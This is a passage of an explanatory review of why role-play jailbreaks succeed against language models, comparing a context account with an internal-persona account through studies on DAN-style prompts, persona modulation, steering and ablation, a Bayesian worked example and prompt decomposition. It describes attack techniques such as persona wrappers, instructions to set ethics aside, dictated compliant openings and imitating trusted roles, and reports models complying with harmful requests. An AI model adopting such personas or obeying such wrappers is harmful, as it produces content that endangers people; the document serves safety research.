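# Why role-play jailbreaks work: conversational context and internal personas in language models

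## What is a role-play jailbreak, and what are the two explanations of it?

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that uses a character, a scenario or both to get an answer that a language model would otherwise refuse to give. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as requests for malware or for help with fraud, and a model usually declines such a request when it appears on its own. When the model is playing a smuggler, it sometimes answers the same request. The request is often undisguised, so the different outcome comes from the words around it or from their effect inside the model.

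There are two explanations of why role-play jailbreaks work. On the context account, the jailbreak works by changing the text the model conditions on, so that compliance becomes the likely continuation. On the representation account, it works by activating an internal persona state, which then changes the model's behaviour. A persona is a consistent pattern of traits and speech that a model can express, such as that of a pirate, a villain or a helpful assistant.

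### What the prompts contain

Most role-play jailbreaks contain more than a character. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls the text around the request a wrapper and divides it into a persona (who the model is supposed to be), a scenario (the situation in which the request comes up) and a suffix (the task, the rules and the instructions on how to answer). A wrapper might cast the model as a retired smuggler, set a scene in which an apprentice asks for advice, and then prescribe the form of the reply. The term "persona jailbreak" tends to obscure the differences between these parts. That is a problem for any explanation based on personas, because much of the jailbreak's effect could come from the answering instructions, which don't have to mention a character.

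Role-play jailbreaks vary in how fully they develop the character. The best-known early prompt, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, gives the model a new name and repeats that DAN has no rules to follow. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with its own method, which supplies a long biography of a character, such as a mercenary, and doesn't mention the model's rules. The model is then supposed to comply because it is staying in character. DAN has little character beyond a name and a lack of rules, so an explanation that fits the mercenary may not fit DAN.

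### Early history

The prompts spread among hobbyists before researchers studied them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They traced the first DAN prompt to a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Later families of prompts built a fictional world around the request, asked for the answer as a narrative, or added a second character who always contradicted the first. Many harmless prompts were very close in meaning to the jailbreaks, because many people want a model to play a part in a game or a story.

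OpenAI responded with patches. After an update in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer) below 10%. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The update seems to have blocked familiar wording more than the underlying technique.

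In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to automate most of the work of writing such prompts. Their method had four steps: choosing a category of harm, writing a request that the model would refuse, thinking of a persona who would go along with it, and writing a prompt that gets the model to adopt that persona. They collected 1,935 answers from each model, using five personas for each of 43 categories, three prompts per persona and three answers per prompt. With these prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% in Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.9% in Vicuna-33B, an open model. These figures are probably too low, since the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-checked sample.

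The experiment provides stronger evidence of the jailbreak's danger than of why it works. The baseline was the bare question with no system prompt, so the comparison changed the persona and all the surrounding instructions together.

These numbers are out of date. Collu and colleagues could not reproduce the attack because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations, though their own biographies still worked on several models up to 2025. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives more recent results. Franco tried six fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play, nearly 47,000 times against each of two Anthropic models. Across all six templates, 0.17% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt after each refusal succeeded much more often, at 8.5% and 5.0% for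 the strongest kind. Persuasive reframing in a single message, which included role-play as one of its strategies, succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on the later Fable 5.1. So the stock prompts now almost never work, but the reframing they relied on still sometimes does.

### From text to answer

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and computes probabilities for the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), where w₁…wₙ are the tokens in the context. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

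Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the model receives the whole conversation as one continuous string, including its own earlier replies. Special markers divide the string into parts, such as the user's turn and the assistant's turn. The scheme of markers is called the chat template. One part, usually at the front, is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the chatbot's developer or operator. In 2020, people typed similar labels by hand to get GPT-3 to answer a question instead of continuing it. ChatGPT turned these labels into markers that the software adds. In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker can normally change only this string, not the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

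During pre-training, a base model learns to predict text from a huge collection of books, web pages, conversations and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting stories and forum threads well requires some model of the people in them, including their goals and ways of speaking. Post-training then adjusts the weights to make replies in the assistant's turn helpful and harmless, which makes the Assistant persona the default. Marks and colleagues go further and treat the Assistant as one character selected from the many that pre-training supplies. Refusal is one habit the model learns in post-training. Inside the model, it is only a high probability for the words of a refusal, though companies may add separate filters around the model.

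### Activations and directions

To get from the string to the probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other tokens in the context, and another component reworks each token's vector separately. The vectors at each layer are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection was 555 tokens long. For a prompt of that length, Llama's activations contain about 73 million numbers before it generates any text.

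Researchers make this manageable by looking for directions. Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers. The model's activations average (5, 4) when it answers some questions as a pirate and (2, 0) when it answers the same questions as the Assistant. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), the pirate direction. Dividing this by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. The projection h·u measures how far any activation h lies along the direction, and is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It is 6.2 for the pirate average and 1.2 for the Assistant average.

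Now take a new conversation with the activation (2, 1), which scores 2. Steering means adding the direction while the model runs, with the prompt unchanged: (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), and the score goes up to 7. Ablation means removing whatever lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For (5, 5), ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Ablating the original (2, 1) gives the same result, so ablating right after steering removes all of the steering's effect. Ablation also overshoots, in a sense, because the Assistant's normal score was 1.2, not 0.

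Real directions come from the same subtraction in thousands of dimensions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector (another name for a persona direction) as this kind of difference in means. Researchers have used a similar method to find a direction that influences refusal. However, the people who chose the two sets of examples also chose the direction's name. If the pirate answers were also longer or ruder, the "pirate direction" includes length and rudeness too.

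### The two accounts at full strength

The context account explains role-play jailbreaks using only next-token prediction. The training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews full of people who do and say terrible things, and in the middle of a crime story, a polite refusal from the criminal is an unlikely continuation. Shanahan and colleagues describe a jailbreak as the user coaxing the model into a part its designers did not intend, which the model then continues to play. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents characters, and the context account does not depend on this. The character is one of several cues, along with scenario, style, format and rules, that can each make compliance slightly more likely.

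Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved within a formal framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Training that makes harmful answers rare but not impossible would therefore always leave some prompt that could produce them. The theorem shows that such prompts exist, but not that role-play prompts succeed for this reason.

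According to the representation account, the model has an internal state that represents the character it is playing, and this state determines its behaviour regardless of which text set it. A biography, a suggestive name and a few lines of dialogue would then all work by setting the same state. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, defend a strong version in which a compliant persona can stop the model from expressing a refusal it has computed. If that's right, a developer could monitor or suppress one internal quantity instead of responding to each new role-play prompt.

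In their weaker forms, both accounts are true and don't conflict. The attacker can only change text, and text can only act through activations. Any two different prompts will produce some difference in those 73 million numbers, so finding an internal change when a jailbreak succeeds proves little. A change along a direction with a suggestive name is not much stronger evidence. For example, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated an "evil" direction while failed direct requests stayed near baseline, as the representation account predicts. But the model had already been fine-tuned to have an evil character, and the jailbreaks both contained a persona and succeeded, while the direct requests did neither. The high activation could simply reflect the presence of a villain in the prompt, and something else could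 have caused the model to comply.

The unresolved question is how the text of a role-play prompt makes the model more likely to comply. The text could change the model's persona state, which then changes the answer. Or it could make compliance more likely in other ways, while the persona state also changes but doesn't affect the answer. Both could happen in one prompt, and the question would then be how much each contributes to the effect.

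### Four tests

Zhong and Li tested whether changing the internal persona, with the prompt fixed, is sufficient to change compliance. They steered two small open models toward a compliant persona and gave them 313 harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the replies were real compliance, and 56% were degenerate output. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refusals fell from 69% to 32%. So an internal change can produce compliance without any role-play text, although it can also just damage the model. Zhong and Li show that their persona direction is far from being the refusal direction with its sign reversed, but a "compliant persona" is still very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The evidence would be stronger if a persona not defined by compliance, such as a pirate, had the same effect.

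A persona state can cause compliance without being what a given jailbreak uses. To test whether a jailbreak depends on it, one has to run the jailbreak, block the change in the persona and see whether the refusal comes back. Zhong and Li's experiment is a partial template for this test. After steering Llama toward the compliant persona, they ablated the same direction, and refusals returned to 96.8%. They ablated at the layer where they had steered, so this figure mostly shows the cancellation from the two-number example. Ablating slightly later in the network is more informative. It brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. But the researchers induced the persona by steering, not with a role-play prompt. A proper test needs real role-play jailbreaks, a random direction for comparison, and harmless requests as well, because a model that refuses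 everything after ablation hasn't regained the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

If personas explain why these jailbreaks work, the character should matter more than the rest of the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a clean test of this, including and omitting the parts of a wrapper in every combination around the same request. Collu and colleagues made a cruder comparison in which the character was only a name. When GPT-3.5-turbo played someone with an everyday name, it gave dangerous content without a disclaimer in none of 40 scenarios. With one of the names the model itself had proposed for a villain, it did so in 17. Another such name worked only once on GPT-3.5-turbo but 19 times on Google's Gemini-1.5-flash, so a name evidently carries different associations in different models.

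Other results make the character look less like an independent cause. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) combined personas with separate jailbreak methods. In Llama-2-7B, a conscientious persona raised attack success by 4 percentage points with one method, 0 with another and 56 with a third. A fixed persona effect can't produce that pattern, but it could come from either a persona state whose effect depends on the rest of the context or a collection of textual cues. Testing whether the specific character matters therefore requires experiments inside the model as well as on the prompt, to see whether the internal direction for that character has more effect than the directions for other characters or a random direction.

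One way to compare the two explanations is to look at how long the persona lasts. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which the opening message cast a Qwen model as a broker of insider information. As the model began to fulfil unethical requests, its activations moved away from the Assistant persona. A run of ordinary requests for explanations then moved them back, and the model refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, where earlier it had complied consistently. The persona faded although nobody had withdrawn the opening message. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the context account, in which the character lasts as long as its description does. A version that also considers later text fits better, because the explanations were part of the context too and were more recent than the opening message.

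The reverse case is hard to set up. If someone deletes the character description and the model processes the remaining conversation afresh, no activations from the deleted passage remain to carry the persona forward. But the model's own replies remain, and they may be written in the character's voice. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes the persona in role-play jailbreaks as something that the model rebuilds from context as it writes. If so, a persona could easily survive the loss of its original instructions, and an experimenter would have to remove the in-character replies too in order to test whether anything more than text had sustained it.

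## How could text in the conversation change the character a model plays?

On the context account, a role-play prompt acts as evidence about who is speaking. A model that has learned to continue text has to continue it differently for a polite assistant than for a retired smuggler, and the prompt makes the smuggler more probable. In symbols, the chance of a given reply is

P(reply | text) = Σ P(reply | persona, text) × P(persona | text)

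where Σ means adding up over all the personas the model could express. P(persona | text) is the probability of a persona given the conversation so far. P(reply | persona, text) is the probability that this persona would give this reply in this conversation. The model's overall chance of answering a harmful request is therefore an average over personas, in which the more probable personas count for more.

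Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the effect of new text:

P(persona | text) ∝ P(text | persona) × P(persona)

P(persona) is the prior, the persona's probability before the prompt arrives. Post-training gives most of this probability to the Assistant. P(text | persona) is how likely the conversation would be if that persona were replying in it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 1.

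### A worked example

Take a model with only two personas, the Assistant and an unrestricted character, and some invented numbers. Before the prompt, the Assistant has a probability of 0.99 and the unrestricted character 0.01. The Assistant complies with a certain harmful request 2% of the time, and the unrestricted character 90% of the time. Overall compliance is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.03

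Now the user adds role-play text that is 200 times likelier in a conversation with the unrestricted character than in one with the Assistant. The weights become 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the Assistant and 0.01 × 200 = 2 for the character. Dividing each by their total, 2.99, gives 0.33 and 0.67. Overall compliance is now

0.33 × 0.02 + 0.67 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61

Compliance goes from about 3% to about 61%, although neither persona has become any more willing to comply. The prompt has only changed which of them is likely to answer. Stronger or weaker role-play text gives other values:

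| How many times likelier the text is under the character | Probability of the character | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 200 | 67% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 86% |

Compliance can't go above 90% here, however much role-play text the user adds, because that is the character's own rate.

A long prompt can reach a factor of 200 in tiny steps. Over 555 tokens, the average length of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, each token needs to be only about 1% likelier under the character. If better post-training made the unrestricted character 100 times rarer, with a prior of 0.0001, the same prompt would raise compliance only to about 4%. Text that was about 20,000 times likelier under the character would bring compliance back to 61%, and at the same rate per token that takes less than twice as much text. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues, in which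 the chance of bad behaviour grows with the prompt's length, relies on this kind of accumulation. Evidence probably builds up more slowly as a real prompt gets longer, since a fifth hint that the speaker is a smuggler adds little to the first four.

The model's reply also changes the probabilities, because it is part of the text. In the example, if the reply opens by complying, the probability of the unrestricted character rises from 67% to 99%. If it opens with a refusal, the Assistant becomes the more likely speaker, at 83%. Marks and colleagues think that many jailbreaks work because, once a response has started out helpful, the consistent way to continue is to keep helping.

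### What the formula leaves open

The formula is true by definition and would still hold if the sum ran over days of the week instead of personas. The persona explanation also makes a claim that could be wrong: once you know which persona is replying, the rest of the role-play text hardly affects the reply.

Suppose instead that the text makes a request look like harmless fiction, and the Assistant's own compliance rises from 2% to 60% while the persona probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01. Overall compliance is then 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.60, almost the same as in the previous example, but without a change of character. The context account still covers this case, because the text has made compliance the likely continuation. An explanation in terms of characters doesn't cover it, and you can't tell from the compliance rate alone which of these changes happened.

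*R²A* (2026), a paper on giving models better personas for particular tasks, makes the same distinction. It divides generation into two stages. In persona selection, the context and any persona description determine the model's current persona state. In persona realisation, that state organises the whole output. The paper treats the state as continuous, which seems more realistic than a list of separate characters. A role-play prompt could affect either stage.

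### From simulators to persona selection

Before most work on jailbreaks, Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what it writes next. In one example, changing a few words about a character called Pat changed Pat's beliefs but not the physics in the story. Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, a GPT-3 model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the ball to land first and added that this was incorrect.

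Andreas also tested the idea in an artificial world with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to continue them. When the network wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. So it had learned to keep to one author within an article, even though the training articles didn't identify their authors. A simple classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for articles by the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

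This early result fits both accounts. The network could learn about the author only from the text, as in the context account. But it stored what it learned in an internal state, and setting that state directly also steered the output. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports a related pattern in Alpaca, a small chat model. As Alpaca read more of a question, a classifier on its activations got better at predicting whether its answer would be truthful.

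Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in the essay "Simulators" thinking of a language model as a simulator and of the characters in its text as simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues developed this into their account of role-play. They describe the model as holding a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. Each new piece of text narrows the distribution. They compare the model to an improv actor who works out the part while playing it.

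Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object can give consistent answers without picking one until the end. If the user regenerates the last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A human player who had chosen an object couldn't do this. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a character works the same way. If so, the same role-play prompt could get an in-character answer on one run and a refusal on the next, as the 67% in the worked example implies.

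Shanahan and colleagues also hold that the base model can produce disagreeable characters but has no authentic voice of its own. On this view, a jailbroken reply does not reveal a true self hidden behind the polite character, as people sometimes think.

They were mostly writing about base models, but role-play jailbreaks target models after post-training. Marks and colleagues address that gap in their persona selection model of February 2026, and they acknowledge that the basic idea isn't new. In their account, post-training refines one of the characters from pre-training, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

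On this view, training examples are evidence about a character, just as a prompt is. Training on a reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some odd findings. Models that learned to insert security holes into code later expressed a wish to harm people, and a model that learned to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

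The explanation also covers why the model doesn't become malicious if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Writing what someone asked for reveals little about the writer's character. In a shorter statement of the view, Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. By the same reasoning, a villain's speech written at a user's request is weak evidence that the writer is a villain. The model could in principle write it while remaining the Assistant, which complicates a simple account of role-play jailbreaks.

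### Why persona selection supports both accounts

In the persona selection model, text causes the change in character, which fits the context account. But the language model also represents characters internally in this theory, and Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inside models. They cite experiments in which adding internal features for sycophancy or sarcasm makes the Assistant behave that way, and others in which the same persona vectors respond to training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation. They also cite *The Assistant Axis*, which found that a direction for Assistant-like characters already exists before post-training.

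*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers could read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from instruction-tuned versions, so pre-training had apparently created the representation. This supports the claim that post-training mostly reuses what is already there, but only indirectly, because recognising emotion in a text is different from having a persona.

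None of this shows that role-play jailbreaks work through these representations. People who hold either account could accept the whole persona selection model and still disagree about whether the jailbreaks work this way.

There is also evidence that post-trained models do more than predict what some character would say. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the user's voice in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, such as writing something harmful. In one version, where heads led to the preferred task, the model continued the passage with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the test. The base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome about 50%, the correct prediction for a fair coin.

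The Assistant's preferences seemed to affect that passage even though the Assistant wasn't speaking in it. Similarly, when Marks and colleagues gave the same model the beginning of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, without any chat format, it always changed the subject. They offer several explanations, including "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes.

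This suggests that a new character can inherit some of the Assistant's refusals, which would make role-play jailbreaks less effective. If the unrestricted character in the worked example complied 10% of the time instead of 90%, the same role-play text would produce about 7% compliance instead of 61%, even though it changed the character just as much. That could be one reason why stock role-play prompts now rarely work, though filters and training on known prompts could also explain it. Marks and colleagues add that a small share of a model's internal features (under 1% in one analysis) appear only after post-training, and that these often relate to things like refusal. So refusal may be partly independent of the character the model plays.

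*On the functional self of LLMs* argues that post-training causes models to settle into consistent personas and stop trying to simulate whoever they think wrote the preceding text. This could mean that models have a very strong prior in favour of the Assistant but still update on the conversation, in which case enough role-play text should eventually change the character. Or models might have largely stopped updating on this kind of evidence, in which case adding more text shouldn't have this effect.

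### Persona transmission through yes/no answers

When text describes a character, it's hard to show that a model inferred the character, because the model may just be following the description. Radmard (2025) avoided this problem in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* by removing the description.

Radmard used pairs of persona prompts. One prompt in each pair made the model give dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport, and the other made it give good advice. After the model had answered some questions in that area, Radmard asked it nonsensical yes/no questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The two personas differed in how strongly they leaned towards yes or no. Radmard picked the questions on which they differed most, and paired each question with the answer that one of the personas favoured more than the other did.

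Radmard then put these questions and answers into a new conversation, without the persona prompt or the advice, and measured the probability the model assigned to a set of good and dangerous answers to safety questions. The control used the same nonsense questions in the same order, but with random answers. In most cases, answers taken from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more probable. As *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* emphasises, only the yes/no answers differ between the conditions, so the wording of the questions can't explain the effect.

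Under Bayes' rule, each answer is a small piece of evidence about which persona is answering. An answer that is twice as likely from one persona as from the other doubles the odds in favor of the first. Eight such one-word answers multiply the odds by 256, which is more than the factor of 200 in the worked example.

The results varied between models. In Mistral Small 24B, the effect appeared in every area of advice and carried over from one area to another, so the answers seemed to convey something like a general willingness to give bad advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected all the areas, and no set of answers affected financial advice much.

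In another variation, Radmard left the dangerous advice in the first conversation but removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes/no answers. These answers made Mistral safer in the new conversation. Radmard suggests that, with no prompt to explain why it had given dangerous advice, the model may have moved to a "defensive" persona, which the answers then carried into the new conversation. This is plausible, but it's an explanation after the fact, and it's easy to think of a persona that would fit a surprising result.

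The experiment differs considerably from a real jailbreak. Radmard chose the questions that worked best and scored answers written in advance, so the results don't show how often a model would give dangerous advice. Radmard also reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

Still, the simplest version of the context account has trouble explaining this result. In that version, a model has read many stories about villains and continues the text as such a story would go, but those stories don't show how a villain would answer questions about teaspoons. More likely, the persona changes some internal state that happens to affect the yes/no answers, and reading those answers later pushes the state back in the same direction. If so, the text carries the persona between conversations through a pattern that depends on the model's internals and that a human reader wouldn't recognise as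 characterisation.

### Who is speaking?

Tags in the chat template mark which parts of a conversation come from the user, the model, and outside sources such as web pages. Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on these tags to tell the sources apart, and found that models rely much more on the style of the text.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to identify which role's tags surrounded each token. The training data was ordinary web text, with each passage repeated inside the tags for five different roles. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags.

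The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out private reasoning before it answers. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the reasoning text an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. When the researchers deleted all the tags, the average was 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside the user's tags, it was 85% again, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was just 2%. The probe was responding to the style of the text, even though it had been trained only on the effect of tags.

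The same thing happened in four open models and 200 real conversations. The probe still assigned user-written text a 76–88% probability of being user text after it was moved into the tags for outside data, and never more than a 20% probability of being outside data. The probe also rated text as less like a system prompt the further it was from the start of the conversation, and inserting system tags later on had no effect.

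This confusion affects behaviour. Ye and colleagues imitated a more trusted role to get harmful requests answered, and their success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they rewrote the same argument in a neutral style. They report that by mid-2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist this particular imitation, but seemed to do so by treating text that resembles their own reasoning as suspicious.

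A role in this sense is a position in the conversation, either the user's or the assistant's, and a persona such as a smuggler could occupy either. The experiment shows that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, and that this inference can override an explicit label. It doesn't show that role-play text makes a model adopt a smuggler's persona. But the label that identifies a reply as the Assistant's may be similarly weak when all the text around it sounds like someone else. That would help explain why a model's own earlier replies can keep a character going, since they supply pages of text in the character's voice.

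### Adding examples to a role prompt

If text changes the character by acting as evidence, it should also be useful for defence. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this prediction explicitly. It starts from the formula above, in which the model updates its beliefs about a hidden "concept" behind the text. A system prompt telling the model that it is a safe assistant should favour a safe persona, and a few examples of that assistant behaving well should strengthen the effect. The paper predicts that examples would weaken a system prompt that sets safe answers as a task, because they would draw attention away from the instruction.

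They tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each on 520 harmful requests, combined with six kinds of jailbreak, including DAN and other role-play prompts. Each defence used either the role prompt or the task prompt, plus three sample exchanges, which were either ordinary questions with ordinary answers or harmful requests with refusals. Another model judged whether the replies were safe.

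Wang and colleagues report that ordinary examples raised the share of safe replies by 2.0 percentage points on average with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 points with the task prompt. But these averages don't cover the same models. The figure for the role prompt leaves out a reasoning model on which the examples backfired, while the figure for the task prompt includes it. Averaging over all five models in both cases gives a much weaker result:

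| Examples added | Change with role prompt | Change with task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and answers | +0.1 points | −6.6 points |
| Harmful requests and refusals | −0.9 points | −8.7 points |

Across the study's four datasets, the average changes with the role prompt were −0.6 and −0.9 points, so the examples didn't strengthen the role prompt overall. They weakened it less than they weakened the task prompt, although the results varied a lot between models. In the reasoning model, refusal examples lowered the role prompt's safe rate by 13.2 points.

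The prediction for ordinary examples was questionable from the start. An unrestricted character would also say that Paris is the capital of France, so by Bayes' rule this exchange shouldn't affect which character seems to be speaking. Refusals should be much stronger evidence, since an unrestricted character would rarely refuse. In the four models other than the reasoning model, refusals did help slightly more, with an average gain of 2.2 points compared with 1.4 for ordinary examples. But the role prompt had already brought these models to safe rates of 95–99%, which left little room to improve.

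If a model's behaviour depends mainly on its character, a system prompt telling it who it is should work better than one telling it what to do. When the two prompts were used on their own, the role prompt did better in three of the five models and the task prompt in the other two. But the role prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling the model who it is.

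### The problem of nonsense strings

Some jailbreaks contain no character, story or argument. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a computer can search for strings of words and symbols that look like gibberish but make an open model comply with harmful requests. If jailbreaks work by making an unrestricted character more probable, it's unclear why these strings work, since they don't suggest any character.

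Marks and colleagues accept that this appears to conflict with their view. They reply that the string exploits a fault in the language model, which then portrays the Assistant badly. They compare this to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the author drunk. The search procedure matters to their argument because it looks for strings that make the reply open compliantly. After such an opening, the model infers that the Assistant must be complying and continues accordingly.

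The second half of this reply works well. A compliant opening has the same effect here as in the worked example, except that the model concludes that this particular Assistant is willing to help. But this explains only what happens after the first few words of the model's response. To produce those words, the string has to change what the model writes without changing which character it is portraying, and the persona selection model classifies this as a fault without explaining it further.

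Marks and colleagues keep their view by accepting that text can make a model comply without changing its character. Role-play prompts might sometimes work this way too. When Wang and colleagues tested jailbreaks on one Huawei model, an evil persona reduced the share of safe replies only from 99.8% to 97.3%, while a prompt that dictated a compliant opening reduced it to 63.1%. Many role-play prompts also specify how the reply should begin, and some of their success could come from that.

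Another possible answer, which Marks and colleagues doubt, is that a string that suggests no character to a human reader could still suggest one to the model. Radmard's nonsense questions are meaningless too, and the answers to them conveyed a persona. One could test this by adding an optimised string to harmless questions and checking whether the answers still sound like the Assistant's. A changed personality would favour this explanation, but if only the refusals disappeared, the objection would stand.

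The broad version of the context account is only that the text made compliance the likely continuation. This is true of any prompt that works, including a nonsense string, so the account explains very little until someone says which features of the text matter and why.

### Can the account predict anything in advance?

The formula has three adjustable quantities, so it can fit almost any result. If a role-play prompt works, one can say that its text was strong evidence for the character. If it fails, one can say that the prior for the Assistant was stronger. If a prompt with no character in it works, one can say that the portrayal was faulty.

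The evidence from training has a similar weakness. If models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, a supporter of persona selection could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless and not malicious, so the Assistant had learned to be careless. A reasonable reply is that the examples inserted security holes nobody had asked for, which is more typical of a malicious programmer than a helpful one, so malice should at least have become more common. The opposite result would have been even harder to explain for the bird names, because people who use nineteenth-century names are surely more likely than others to be writing in the nineteenth century. But these are mostly explanations of results that people already knew about, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and whether it will hold as post-training grows.

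The formula becomes much more useful if researchers measure its parts separately. A researcher can firmly establish a character in one conversation and the Assistant in another, then record how often each complies with the same requests. Because the model assigns a probability to any passage, the researcher can also find P(text | persona) for a new role-play prompt by computing the prompt's probability after each conversation. The researcher could then estimate the prior, the only remaining part, from one jailbreak and hold it fixed. With these values, the formula would predict a specific compliance rate for every other jailbreak.

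Some predictions don't need exact numbers. Adding text that is equally likely under both personas should have no effect, however long it is. Adding more role-play text should increase compliance only up to the character's own rate. And if a prompt changes the answer to a harmful request by changing the character, it should also change the answers to harmless questions. A model playing a smuggler should sound like one when asked about the weather or its childhood. If it answers those questions as the Assistant while complying with the harmful request, the prompt has produced compliance in some way other than changing the character.

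## Which parts of a role-play prompt reverse a refusal?

Chowdhury and colleagues split role-play prompts into parts and tested every combination. The scenario and the closing instructions did more to reverse refusals than the named character did. This is evidence against the character being the main cause, although a scenario can imply a character without naming one. It also gives some support to a third explanation of role-play jailbreaks, that a model's training to follow instructions competes with its training to refuse.

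### Matched requests and four templates

The experiment used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public test sets. For each one, the researchers wrote a benign request with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. If the harmful request were for a program that steals passwords, the benign one could be for a program that checks how strong a password is. Putting both into the same wrapper helps separate the effects of the harm from those of the topic. However, nobody checked the pairs independently, and at least one of the "benign" requests was still harmful.

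The four wrappers cast the model as an analyst writing an academic report on threats, a military intelligence officer preparing a briefing, a member of a red team (a group that plays the attacker in a security exercise) and a historian of security breaches. Unlike DAN or a retired smuggler, all four are legitimate professionals with a plausible reason to discuss harmful methods.

Each wrapper consists of a persona, a scenario and a suffix of instructions, and the researchers could remove any of these parts. In some wrappers, the instructions tell the model to set real-world rules or ethics aside.

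The researchers tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba. All are small by current standards.

### How far refusals fell

The models refused 41.0–99.4% of bare requests, depending on the model and test set, but 0–10.4% of wrapped ones, averaged over the four wrappers.

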